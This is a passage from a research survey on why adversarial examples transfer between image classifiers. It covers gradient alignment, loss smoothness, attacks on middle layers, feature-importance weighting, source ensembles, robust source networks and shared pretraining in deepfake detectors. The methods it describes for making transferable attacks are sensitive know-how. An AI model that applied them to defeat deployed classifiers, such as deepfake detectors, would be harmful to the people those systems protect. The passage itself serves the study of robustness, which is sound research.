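Some researchers explain transfer by the shape of the loss rather than by features. If an attacker moves an image a small distance $\varepsilon$ along the source's gradient, the target's loss rises by approximately

$$\varepsilon \times \lVert g_T \rVert \times \cos\theta ,$$

where $g_T$ is the target's gradient and $\theta$ the angle between the two networks' gradients. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) identifies this cosine as a measure of how well an attack transfers. In the two-classifier example it is 0.2 when both classifiers prefer their private feature and 0.8 when both prefer the shared one. Gradient alignment therefore reflects feature preference as well as which features the networks have. It is not an independent measure of either, because the attack follows the same gradient.

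The approximation breaks down if the gradient changes direction quickly. An attack may then climb a small peak in the source's loss that the target's loss doesn't have. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) measures this roughness by how fast the gradient changes along the most curved direction, averaged over images. Building on the transfer bounds in *TRS* (2021), it proves a lower bound on the transfer rate that rises with gradient similarity and with the smoothness of the source. The bound uses the lowest similarity on any image, so a single image on which the gradients disagree can make it very weak.

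Several results are easier to explain by roughness than by shared features. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, improved transfer by averaging the gradient over slightly altered copies of the image, without changing either network. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) compares nine attacks designed to stabilise the gradient. With an Inception-v3 as the source, ranking the attacks by how little the loss varied around the attacked image gave the same order as ranking them by how well they transferred. All nine attacks started from the same network, so its features cannot explain why some transferred better than others, though the attacks may have disturbed different features.

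How long the source network is trained also affects transfer. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) tracked source networks during training and found that transfer often peaked and then declined while gradient similarity stayed about the same. Something other than gradient alignment at the original image must have made the later attacks transfer less well.

Smoothness alone does not predict transfer either. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on large input gradients, which made it much smoother. Attacks from this network succeeded against a DenseNet-121 63.7% of the time at a budget of 4/255, compared with 70.7% for attacks from a network trained without the penalty. At 8/255, the smoother network's attacks did better, by 96.9% to 93.0%. Sharpness-aware minimisation smoothed the loss less than the penalty did, but attacks from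 the resulting network succeeded 88.5% of the time at 4/255. Its gradients also aligned better with those of networks trained in other ways. Across the training methods they compared, transfer became more closely related to smoothness and less closely related to gradient similarity as the budget grew. This makes sense because a larger perturbation moves the input farther, so its success depends more on whether the gradient keeps its direction.

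### Which observations separate the explanations?

The best evidence against a purely roughness-based explanation comes from linear networks. The scores in Stevinson and colleagues' main experiment are linear functions of the input, so the difference between any two scores has the same gradient everywhere. Transfer still ranged from 5% to 98%, which roughness cannot explain but different arrangements of the same features can.

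*Going Further* (Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon, 2023) offers evidence on the other side. Attacks often transfer better from a source whose training stopped early, and a common explanation is that networks learn robust features first and non-robust ones later. The paper tests this with sources trained on the robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 made by Ilyas and colleagues. If this explanation were right, longer training should make attacks transfer better from the non-robust source and worse from the robust one. Instead, transfer from both sources peaked partway through training and then declined. Attacks from an ordinary network also worked best at the same stage of its training, whether the target was trained on robust or non-robust data.

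The peak came just after the researchers cut the learning rate, the size of the training steps, to a tenth. When they moved the cut, the peak moved with it, and there was no peak when the learning rate stayed constant. The sharpness of the loss with respect to the network's weights dropped at the same moment, but an attack depends on how the loss changes with the image. Zhang and colleagues found that making the loss smoother with respect to the weights only slightly and unreliably makes it smoother with respect to the image.

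The experiment is good evidence against the claim that networks learn robust features first, though Crawford and colleagues found that the robust dataset probably still contains non-robust features. It is weaker evidence against shared features in general, because Gubri and colleagues use transfer to measure how similar two networks' representations are, so the experiment cannot show separately whether the similarity changed. They also suggest that longer training leads the source network into sharp minima where its representation is too specific, which is partly an explanation in terms of features.

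Asymmetric transfer is harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues found that iterative attacks from a DenseNet-121 fooled a VGG-13 58.7% of the time, but attacks from the VGG-13 fooled the DenseNet-121 only 15.9% of the time. They argue that similarity cannot explain this difference, because it is the same in both directions. But one network can use all of another's features plus others, as Ono and colleagues' metamers suggested for VGG networks. If the VGG-13 uses all of the DenseNet's features plus others, attacks on the VGG would often disturb features that the DenseNet lacks, while attacks on the DenseNet would mostly disturb features that both networks use. A rougher loss in the VGG would produce the same asymmetry, and neither study tested which explanation is correct.

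The two explanations are also compatible. An attacker who follows a rough loss may use much of the perturbation budget on irregularities of the source, and smoothing would leave more of it for features that other networks share. Sharpness-aware minimisation fits this account, since it made bugs rarer in tests by Crawford and colleagues and produced better sources in tests by Zhang and colleagues. Smoothing would still not help if the target lacked those features or arranged them very differently. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) likewise finds that flatter attacks transfer better if the difference between source and target is limited.

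## Can an attack be steered towards shared features?

If two networks share some features, an attack that disturbs only those features in the source should also fool the target. Researchers have tried several ways to find the shared features using only the source, and each published method is in effect a test of this hypothesis.

### Which layer to disturb

An ordinary attack works on the class scores in the last layer. In *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) instead attacked earlier layers, one at a time, in a VGG-19, a DenseNet-121 and a ResNet-50. For each layer, they trained small classifiers that use the layer's activations to each estimate the probability that an image belongs to one particular class. To get an image of an owl classified as a fire engine, the attack looks for a perturbation that makes the fire-engine classifier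 give a high probability. The most successful version also pushes the activations away from their original values.

Targeted attacks transferred best to other networks when they used a layer near the middle of the source network. The best layer depended on the source but not on the target. On a scale from 0 (the earliest layer tested) to 13 (the output), it was layer 7 when the source was the DenseNet-121 and layer 8 when it was the ResNet-50. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes and a budget of 16/255, a standard attack on the DenseNet-121's class scores made the ResNet-50 output the chosen class 2.2% of the time, compared with 30.9% for the attack on layer 7.

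Inkawhich and colleagues interpret the peak in transfer as the point where features change from task-specific to model-specific. In their view, a network first builds the features that any network would need for the task, and its later layers process them in ways specific to that network. But this doesn't explain why transfer peaks there if the transition is defined by the peak.

They offer some evidence that does not depend on transfer. In early layers, the extra classifiers' answers bore little resemblance to the network's own output, and the resemblance rose sharply just after the best layer. But this measures how close a layer is to the source's output, not whether other networks have its features. Accurate networks mostly agree on the labels of ordinary photographs, so the features of a layer that resembles the output could be widely shared, at least on photographs. Moreover, when Li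 and colleagues compared four AlexNets directly, they found the best-matched filters in the first layer, not in the middle.

Attacks on early layers may also transfer poorly because, as Inkawhich and colleagues suggest, these layers do not yet contain the concepts of the classes. This fits their finding that such attacks caused many errors in other networks but rarely produced the chosen class. A good layer for a targeted attack would need features that are both shared and informative about the class.

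They also trained extra classifiers inside the target networks to detect evidence for the chosen class. Attacks on the source's class scores produced this evidence mainly in the source's last layers, while attacks on the best layer produced it throughout both networks. This is one of the few studies to check what an attack does to the target's activations as well as its output. However, the extra classifiers detect any evidence for "fire engine", so the two networks could be responding to different features of fire engines.

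Part of the gap may also come from the small number of search steps. All of these attacks took ten, whereas the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues uses 300 for targeted attacks. The benchmark concludes that targeted attacks on intermediate representations consistently beat attacks on the class scores, but its own figures don't support this. A plain attack on the class score of a ResNet-50 made a VGG-16 predict the chosen class 22.8% of the time. On the same pair, the three methods that the benchmark describes as using intermediate representations succeeded 54.2%, 11.5% and 5.0% of the time.

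### What an attack on a middle layer changes

Nakka and Salzmann (2021), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, examined the features directly. For each of a sample of filters, they generated an image that strongly activates it. Filters near the input responded to colours and edges, those in the middle to textures, and those near the output to objects. The textures looked alike in different networks. Nakka and Salzmann judged this resemblance by eye, so the evidence is weak, but it doesn't depend on whether an attack transfers.

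They then trained a generator, a network that turns any image into an attacked one in a single pass, to change a middle layer's activations as much as possible. With a perturbation budget of 10/255, its images fooled the other networks 86.8% of the time on average across five source networks, compared with 76.5% for the best earlier generator, which attacked the network's output.

Nakka and Alahi (2025), in *NAT*, found that this attack, which is meant to disturb everything in a layer, hardly changed about 424 of the 512 neurons (here, convolutional filters) in the VGG-16 layer under attack. The neurons that changed most all responded to similar circular textures, and the attacked images showed nearly the same circular pattern whatever the original picture. The attack may therefore mostly disturb one feature, and its success on a target depends on how much the target uses that feature.

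Nakka and Alahi first used a small part of the data to train a separate generator for each of the 512 neurons. They ranked the neurons by how well these attacks worked on a DenseNet-121, then fully trained the generators for the top 40. The top-ranked generator fooled 16 convolutional networks 84.0% of the time on average, compared with 71.5% for the generator that attacks the whole layer. It fooled seven transformers only 25.0% of the time.

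They conclude that individual neurons provide a common basis for transfer. But they chose the neurons by how well attacks on them transferred, so the result can't show which neurons are shared. A better test could use the 512 separate attacks. It would first measure how closely each neuron matches some neuron in the target on ordinary photographs, as Li and colleagues did, and then check whether attacks on the well-matched neurons transfer best.

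### Weighting features by importance

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a way to find the shared features within a layer. They assume that features belonging to the object in the picture matter to every network, and that each network also picks up noisy features of its own. To separate the two, they damage the picture at random and see which features stay important:

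1. Make 30 copies of the image and delete each pixel with a probability of 30%, independently in each copy.
2. For each copy, compute the gradient of the correct class's score with respect to the activations of a middle layer. This measures how much each activation supports the correct answer.
3. Average the 30 gradients. The result is a weight $\Delta_j$ for each activation $f_j$.
4. Search for a perturbation within the budget that makes the weighted sum of activations as small as possible:

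$$\mathcal{L}(x') = \sum_j \Delta_j\, f_j(x') .$$

Here $x'$ is the attacked image. The search lowers activations that support the correct class and raises those that count against it. Suppose one activation responds to a cat's ear and another to a speckle in the background. In three damaged copies, the gradients for the ear are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and those for the speckle are 2.0, −1.9 and −0.1. The averages are 1.0 and 0, so the attack concentrates on the ear. An attack that used only the first copy would concentrate on the speckle.

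One experiment used Inception-ResNet-v2, a large convolutional network, as the source model, with a budget of 16/255. The baseline was a momentum attack, which iteratively attacks the model's output and averages each step's gradient with earlier ones.

| Attack | Inception-ResNet-v2 (source) | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| momentum attack | 99.3% | 40.1% | 46.9% | 60.2% |
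| same middle layer, no weights | 77.0% | 56.4% | 50.2% | 70.6% |
| importance weights | 89.2% | 71.8% | 71.4% | 81.1% |

With importance weights, the attack did worse on the source and much better on every other network. We would expect this if the attack had moved from the source's own features to shared ones. In the two-classifier example, the smallest attack on the first classifier has a size of 0.54 and relies mostly on that classifier's private feature, while an attack on the shared feature alone needs a size of 1.2. The loss on the source can be small. When the source was an Inception-v3, success on it fell only from 100% to 98.3%, while success on the ResNet-50 rose from 33.1% to 70.4%.

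The middle row of the table shows that the weights account for only part of the gain. An earlier, unweighted attack, which pushes the same layer's activations away from their original values, achieved about half of the gain on the ResNet-50, reaching 56.4%, but only about a quarter from the Inception-v3. Wang, Guo and colleagues also compared the averaged gradient with the gradient of the undamaged image. The average gave better transfer in every case they tried, though this does not establish why.

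### Is a stable feature a shared one?

The method assumes that if a feature stays important in the source network when pixels are missing, other networks probably use it too. This assumption can fail in both directions. In Allen-Zhu and Li's account, one network learns to recognise cars by their wheels and another by their headlights. The wheels are still visible in a picture with 30% of its pixels missing, so the first network's wheel feature would get a high weight even though the second network lacks it.

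Conversely, a shared feature may not survive the damage. In the altered digits of Tramèr and colleagues, the class depends on the relation between two central pixels. Any quadratic model can learn this feature, so two such models would share it. But if an attacker deletes 30% of the pixels at random, both central pixels remain only 49% of the time. The averaged gradient would therefore understate the importance of a feature that both models use.

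For photographs, the evidence that the weights pick out shared features comes from transfer rates and attention maps, which mark the regions that most influence a network's answer. The maps of a VGG-16 and an Inception-v3 both cover the object before the attack and unimportant regions after it. These maps show which regions a network relies on, but not which features it uses within them. Two networks could both rely on a dog's head while one uses its fur and the other its outline. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses similar maps, with the same limitation, to explain why adversarially trained networks make good sources for transfer attacks.

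Transfer rates also influenced the design of the attack. Wang, Guo and colleagues chose the layer partly by testing how well attacks on several candidates transferred. They found that deleting 20 to 30% of the pixels worked best against ordinary networks, and about 10% against adversarially trained ones. If the features that stay stable when pixels are deleted were simply the shared ones, the best percentage to delete would probably not depend on the target.

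The way an image is damaged to compute the weights also affects transfer. Luo, Ge and Wang (2025), in *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability*, observe that deleting pixels or patches mainly disturbs an image's coarse content, so they added noise to its fine detail instead. Attacks from an Inception-v3 then transferred better to seven other networks, and transfer improved further when the noise affected a wider range of detail. Their full method replaces blocks of the image with blocks from other classes and mixes up its frequencies.

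These results have two possible explanations. Each kind of damage may reveal different features that are specific to the source model, so mixing more kinds leaves a purer set of shared features. Alternatively, averaging over more varied copies may give a smoother gradient. Wu and colleagues found that smoother gradients improve transfer even when the attack doesn't select features. Both explanations predict the same success rates. To distinguish them, researchers would have to check whether activations with high weights have counterparts in the target model more often than activations with low weights.

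### Attacking several networks at once

With several source networks, an attacker no longer has to guess from one network what the others use. Extending the two-classifier example shows why this helps. Suppose there are $n$ source classifiers. All of them give weight 1 to the shared feature $s$, and each gives weight 2 to a private feature of its own. Their average score is

$$\bar{C} = s + \frac{2}{n}\,(a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_n).$$

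The shared feature keeps its weight of 1, but the weight of each private feature shrinks to $2/n$. The most efficient attack on the average lowers each feature in proportion to its weight. For every unit by which it lowers $s$, its total size is

$$\sqrt{1 + n\cdot\frac{4}{n^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{n+4}{n}} .$$

An unseen classifier with the score $s + 2b$ responds only to the change in $s$. As before, every feature starts at 0.4 and the score at 1.2, so $s$ must fall by 1.2. The total change needed is therefore $1.2\sqrt{(n+4)/n}$. The same calculation gives the change needed to fool the sources.

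| Number of sources | Change needed on the sources | Change needed on an unseen classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 2.68 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 1.70 |
| 16 | 1.07 | 1.34 |

As the number of sources grows, both columns approach 1.2, the value for an attack on the shared feature alone. The attack becomes less efficient on each source and more efficient on a classifier that is not a source. The attacker does not need to know which feature is shared, because averaging over the sources singles it out.

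Attacks on real networks also improve with more sources. In one test in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025), going from three source networks to four raised average success on eight targets from 40.6% to 45.2%. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, went much further, with up to 64 classifiers of many designs. They ran targeted attacks with a budget of 8/255 against seven other networks, including transformers. With $T$ sources, the success rate roughly followed

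$$\text{success} = \alpha \log T + C ,$$

where $\alpha$ depends on the target's architecture and $C$ also on the chosen class and the settings. Each doubling adds the same number of percentage points, so going from 32 sources to 64 helps as much as going from one to two. The formula can't hold indefinitely, because success cannot exceed 100%. For untargeted attacks, Liu and colleagues had to reduce the budget to 2/255 to keep the rates from levelling off.

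The steady gains may come from features that only some networks share, like the concepts in Thasarathan and colleagues' dictionary that were active mainly in two of three networks. An attacker with only a few source networks could easily mistake such a feature for one that every network has, and would correct the mistake by adding more.

The simplest way to combine the sources is to average their gradients, but as Liu and colleagues added networks, the average shrank towards zero and the search stalled. They suggest that ordinary networks' gradients point in largely random directions. The average of 30 equally long gradients pointing in random directions is about 18% as long as each one. In the example above, the average would stop shrinking once only the shared part remained, so an average near zero suggests that the shared part is small. But they measured the gradient after ten steps of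 the attack, which may already have exploited most of the shared part.

The logarithmic growth appeared only with methods that reduce the conflict, for instance by favouring perturbations on which the networks' gradients agree. As sources were added, the perturbations also looked more like the chosen class, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the attack had found common features. This is better evidence than the success rate alone, because people can judge what a perturbation looks like without knowing whether it fooled a network. Menn and colleagues similarly found that perturbations averaged over many networks show the object's outline.

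*Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) analyses the general case, measuring transfer by the average loss over all the networks an attacker might face. For a squared loss, this average is exactly the loss of the average prediction plus the variance of the predictions. Suppose the correct output is 1, and two networks output −1 and 0 on an attacked image. Their losses are 4 and 1, which average 2.5. The average prediction is −0.5, which has a loss of 2.25, and the variance adds the remaining 0.25.

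An attack on a feature that all networks use in the same way moves their predictions together, so it raises the first part. An attack that affects some networks far more than others can raise the variance instead, so the formula also allows for attacks that don't work only through shared features. Yao and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the best attack on the sources can fall short of the best possible attack. One term in this limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of sources, so using four times as many sources halves it. They tested their recommendations, which include using more varied sources, on 54 networks.

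Variety among the sources matters because averaging removes only the features that differ between them. Suppose the sources are all convolutional networks with the score $s + 2c$, and the target is a transformer that lacks $c$. The average score is still $s + 2c$, and the change needed on the target stays at 2.68 however many sources there are.

In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, a momentum attack on a ResNet-50 alone fooled the ViT 14.5% of the time and the Swin transformer 28.1%. When the attack used four convolutional networks together, the rates rose to 32.2% and 65.3%. Many of the features that limited transfer from the ResNet-50 must therefore differ among the four networks. The remaining failures could come from features that convolutional networks share, but the attack also had to fool four networks within the same perturbation budget, leaving less for each feature.

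The benchmark also tested the method for encouraging agreement that Liu and colleagues built on. With these four source networks, it fooled the ViT 23.9% of the time, less often than the plain combination did. Conflict between gradients may be a minor problem with so few networks.

### One perturbation for many images

An attacker can also average over images instead of networks, to find a universal perturbation that works on most of them. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) proposed an algorithm that goes through a set of images and adds the pattern found so far to each. If the label stays the same, the algorithm adds to the pattern the smallest further change that alters the label, then trims the pattern to fit the budget. It repeats this until the pattern works on enough of the images.

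A universal perturbation is a single pattern that works on many images, but it doesn't necessarily work on other networks. With a budget of 10 on the scale from 0 to 255, the pattern computed for a ResNet-152 changed the label of 84.0% of new images on that network, but only 45.5% to 50.5% on five others. The pattern for a VGG-19 transferred better, changing 53.6% to 73.5% of labels on other networks, with the highest rate on the closely related VGG-16.

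We would expect this from the example. If a classifier gives weight 2 to its private feature on every image, averaging over images doesn't reduce that weight. It removes features that matter only for particular images. A universal pattern may still transfer if the feature that dominates one network also dominates another, as Shah and colleagues found on their artificial data. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues obtained five nearly unrelated patterns for one GoogLeNet by changing the order of the images, so a network has more than one such weakness.

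### Comparing the methods under equal conditions

Most papers introduce an attack and report that it beats earlier ones, but they use different networks, settings and rival methods. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues avoids this problem. The table compares methods that weight or modify features, all with a ResNet-50 as the source network.

| Attack | How it chooses what to disturb | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
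|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| momentum attack | does not select features | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| FIA | gradients averaged over copies with missing pixels | 71.2% | 40.2% | 12.6% | 33.1% |
| RPA | the same, with missing patches of various sizes | 85.8% | 76.3% | 35.9% | 62.1% |
| BFA | gradients averaged over images from the course of an attack | 94.1% | 84.8% | 52.7% | 82.3% |
| P2FA | changes important features directly, then finds matching pixels | 97.9% | 84.0% | 43.7% | 83.2% |

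The feature importance-aware attack (FIA) of Wang, Guo and colleagues beat the momentum attack by 13 points on the VGG-16 but did slightly worse on the ViT. All the targets in the original paper were convolutional, so its results could not show that the features FIA attacks are also important to transformers. Even between convolutional networks, the gain depends on the set-up. Success on an Inception-v3 rose from 57.2% to 85.3% in the original paper, with a ResNet-152 as the source, but by less than 3 points in the benchmark, with a ResNet-50 as the source. The source, its training or the choice of layer could explain the difference.

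Later methods did much better on every target, including the transformers. P2FA did better than BFA on the VGG-16 but worse on the ViT. If the two methods differed only in how completely they isolated the features that all classifiers share, we would expect the same one to do better on every target. They may instead disturb different features, each of which matters more to some networks than to others.

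Wang and colleagues criticise many earlier comparisons as unfair. For example, an attack called VMI-FGSM, which stabilises the gradient by sampling points near the image, had a higher average success rate than 10 of the 21 gradient-based attacks that the benchmark lists after it. Some attacks that transform the input image had looked strong because their designers compared them with gradient-based attacks rather than with other input-transformation attacks. A large gain over a weak baseline may be poor evidence for the idea behind a new method.

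They also warn against comparing methods from different categories, because attackers can combine them and some need far more computation. The warning matters here because the most successful attack on the ViT does not explicitly select features. It averages gradients over many transformations of the image and random changes to it. Its attacks computed on the ResNet-50 fooled the VGG-16 98.8% of the time and the ViT 90.6% of the time. This confirms that ordinary attacks have low success rates on the ViT mostly because of how they search. It does not prove that selecting features is a mistake, because averaging over transformed images may select them indirectly.

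The targeted results are more informative about shared features, because with 1,000 classes a random error would almost never produce the chosen one. The best targeted attack in the benchmark learns at each step which image transformations to apply. It made the VGG-16 output the chosen class 80.5% of the time and the ViT 41.5% of the time. The perturbations must therefore contain evidence for that class that both the ResNet-50 and the ViT can use, though each may use a different part of it.

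## Does training make classifiers share weaknesses or keep them apart?

The way a classifier is trained affects how much it has in common with others. For example, sharpness-aware training makes adversarial bugs rarer, and changing the training method can shift a network's preference between texture and shape. If many organisations use the same training method, or start from the same public network, an attack on one of their classifiers may work on the rest.

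### Slightly robust sources

Adversarial training replaces the loss on each training image with the worst loss an attacker could cause within a budget ε:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

This objective penalises fragile features such as the ripple in the earlier example, which points to the wrong class under attack.

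In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) used ResNet-50s, each trained with a different value of ε, as individual sources for targeted attacks on ordinary ImageNet classifiers. The attacks had a budget of 16/255. The table shows how often they made the target classifier output the chosen class.

| Training budget of the source (L2) | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | ViT | CLIP |
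|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 40.0% | 77.9% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 78.8% | 84.0% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 62.4% | 67.0% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

Adversarial training with an L2 budget of only 0.1 doubled the success rate on the VGG-16 and raised it more than eightfold on the ViT. That budget changes each value by about a fifteenth of one colour step when spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an image. By comparison, an attack that uses the full 16/255 everywhere has an L2 norm of about 24.

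Springer and colleagues conclude that a slightly robust network has features in common with every ordinary network they tested, while ordinary networks overlap much less with one another. Inferring shared features from transfer is circular, but they partly avoid this by also examining the targets' activations. They perturbed 990 images so that the source's activations in the second-to-last layer matched those for one of ten other photographs, and checked whether the target's activations moved towards the same photograph. In the VGG-16, the average cosine similarity was 0.33 with an ordinary source, 0.53 with a source trained with a budget of 0.1, and 0.33 with a budget of 5. In the ViT, it rose from 0.07 to 0.21 and fell back to 0.09. The test shows that many of the target's activations change, not only its label, but it still depends on a perturbation that transfers.

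They suggest that the decline at high training budgets occurs because very robust networks do not use fragile features that ordinary networks use. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021), an earlier paper by the same team, proposes that attacks on slightly robust networks disturb fragile features because many of these features respond to small parts of larger, visible patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. To test this, the team trained networks on relabelled attacks with fixed labels, so that only fragile features indicated the right class. They then tested these networks on images rebuilt to contain only the features of an adversarially trained network. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, accuracy was 22% to 24%, about twice the 11% expected from guessing. On CIFAR-10, it was 11% to 14%, compared with 10% from guessing, so the evidence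 there is slight.

### Harder to attack, better to attack from

A network that resists direct attacks better than another can still be the better source of attacks that transfer. Suppose a robust feature $s$, which all the networks share, has the value 1 in some image, and two fragile features $a$ and $b$ have the value 0.2. The attacker can change each feature separately and equally easily. The target is an ordinary network that computes $s + 5b$. One source is an ordinary network that computes $s + 5a$, and the other is an adversarially trained network that computes $2s$. All three scores are 2, and a network changes its answer when its score reaches zero.

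| Source | Change needed to fool the source | Change needed, in the same direction, to fool the target |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary, $s + 5a$ | 0.39 | 10.2 |
| adversarially trained, $2s$ | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Fooling the adversarially trained source takes a change more than twice as large as fooling the ordinary one. But the attacker cannot fool it through a fragile feature that only it uses, so the whole change goes into the feature that the target also uses. With a budget of 2, the attack from the adversarially trained source fools the target, while the attack from the ordinary source falls far short.

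Smoothness may account for part of the effect. Adversarial training also tends to smooth the loss, and Zhang and colleagues found that a smoother source model can produce better attacks at larger budgets even if it wasn't adversarially trained.

### Do robust networks have the same features?

To compare features without relying on small perturbations, researchers must first account for features that occur together. *a better index of similarity*, an online account of the work by Jones and colleagues described below, gives the example of one network that detects cats' ears and another that detects cats' tails. Most photographs that show ears also show a tail, so the two neurons usually fire together. Linear CKA, a popular similarity score from 0 to 1, equals the squared correlation when each network has a single neuron. If the ear and tail neurons have a correlation of 0.8, the score is 0.64,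 even though the networks share no features.

Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, separated such features by inverting a network's representation. Their method starts from a picture of another class, such as a toucan, and adjusts it until the network's activations match those for a photograph of a cat. With the tail network, this produces a toucan with a cat's tail and no ears, and the ear network does not respond to it. Metamers are produced in a similar way, but the search starts from noise instead of a photograph. Among nine ordinary architectures, the average similarity was 0.67 on photographs and much lower on inverted images. The similarity between architectures rose as the networks became more robust.

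The overlap between robust and ordinary networks was asymmetric. One would expect this if ordinary networks use most of the robust features plus fragile ones of their own, which would also help explain why robust networks are good sources of transferable attacks. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) independently developed a similar measure in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*. They found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 brought ResNets and VGGs to a high level of shared invariance.

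Jones and colleagues suggest that robust networks tend towards a universal set of representations. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) tested this idea on three datasets with four similarity measures. For inverted images, similarity rose with robustness on all three datasets. For ordinary photographs, it rose consistently only on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only one of the four measures showed a significant trend for these photographs.

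As robustness increased, pairs of networks also gave the same label to a smaller share of ordinary photographs. Robust networks make more errors, which gives them more opportunities to disagree, but their lower accuracy can't fully explain the drop. Klabunde and colleagues removed the final layer of the most robust ImageNet networks and trained a new one on the same features. The new classifiers were less accurate than the originals, yet most pairs agreed more often than before, and more often than pairs of ordinary networks. So the robust networks had learned similar features but weighted them differently. Adversarial training seems to make features more model-agnostic without giving networks the same preferences among them.

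### One attack on many robust classifiers

*Defense That Attacks* (December 2025) is the largest recent comparison of sources. The study adversarially trained 36 architectures, including convolutional networks and transformers. Its transfer tests used four small networks as sources and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The attacks were untargeted, with a budget of 16/255. The table gives the average accuracy of the targets.

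| Target | No attack | Attack from ordinary sources | Attack from adversarially trained sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 78.3% | 32.9% | 26.6% |
| adversarially trained | 64.3% | 48.1% | 13.2% |

Attacks from robust sources removed about four fifths of the robust targets' accuracy, compared with about a quarter for attacks from ordinary sources. Against ordinary targets, the robust sources' advantage was only 6 points on average, and it disappeared when the source and target belonged to the same family. Attacks from an ordinary DenseNet-121 reduced the accuracy of an ordinary DenseNet-201 to 8.5%, compared with 12.0% for attacks from an adversarially trained DenseNet-121. The same happened between two EfficientNets and between two vision transformers. This is likely because networks in the same family share some fragile features that adversarial training removes from the source.

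The robust networks had been trained against a budget of only 2/255, an eighth of the attacker's. A perturbation of 16/255 can damage visible parts of an object, so low accuracy may partly reflect a degraded image. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, object to large budgets for untargeted attacks for this reason and use 4/255 in their main test. They compare an ordinary and an adversarially trained classifier from each of four architectures: ResNet-50, ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin.

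They also measured sensitivity separately from attack success. They marked each colour value in an image +1 if raising it would increase the loss, −1 if raising it would decrease the loss, and 0 if it would make almost no difference. The resulting maps for ordinary classifiers had a cosine similarity near zero with one another and with those of robust classifiers. Among robust classifiers, the similarity was consistently positive, even between architectures, and the sensitive values were concentrated on the object. The maps show that the alignment is present before any attack, although, like gradient alignment, they are not an independent measure of features.

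Wang, Zheng and colleagues use these maps to explain the asymmetry between sources. An attack on an ordinary network spreads over many values that a robust target does not use, while an attack on a robust network concentrates on values that other networks also use. With a larger budget of 16/255, a plain iterative attack from a robust Swin fooled an ordinary ConvNeXt 68.0% of the time and an ordinary ViT 71.4%. The rates from an ordinary ResNet-50 were 8.8% and 3.0%. The two sources differ in architecture as well as training, so adversarial training may not explain the whole difference.

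At 4/255, attacks transferred between robust classifiers only 5.8% of the time on average. Direct attacks succeeded 14% to 42% of the time, so a transferred attack was on average about 18% as successful as a direct attack on the same target. Direct attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 succeeded 100% of the time, but attacks made against it fooled the other ordinary classifiers only 2.8% of the time. Robust classifiers therefore share a larger part of their remaining weakness, but they have less weakness to exploit. The study's subtitle, "One Breach Exposes the Family", is for now a warning about future attacks on these classifiers.

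The warning has more support for purifiers, which are meant to clean an image before it reaches an ordinary classifier. One attack, computed through a single purifier, succeeded 80.4% of the time on average across eight others and the unprotected classifier. All of these systems used the same ResNet-50, which must have helped the attack transfer, but sharing a classifier wasn't sufficient. When the researchers computed the attack through a simple smoothing filter instead, it fooled the same ResNet-50 behind DiffPure, a much stronger purifier, only 7.4% of the time.

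### Shared pretraining

Many classifiers start as a network that someone else trained on a large dataset and are then trained further on a smaller one. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, examined how much this common origin matters in deepfake detectors, which label a picture of a face as authentic or manipulated. They built 60 detectors, one for each combination of six backbones (network designs), two kinds of pretraining (ImageNet or face recognition) and five sets of manipulated training images. They used each detector as the source for two attacks on 2,000 test images, producing 240,000 perturbed images with a budget of 8/255.

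Mamede and colleagues compared pairs of classifiers that differed in whether they shared one property but matched in the others. A simple average over pairs with the same backbone could mislead, because those pairs may also differ in other ways. The table shows how many percentage points each shared property added to the success rate. AutoAttack is a standard combination of attacks. CW-EOT looks for a perturbation that still works when the image is slightly rotated, shifted, rescaled or noisy.

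| Source and target share | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| the same backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| the same kind of pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| the same training images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| only the broad family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

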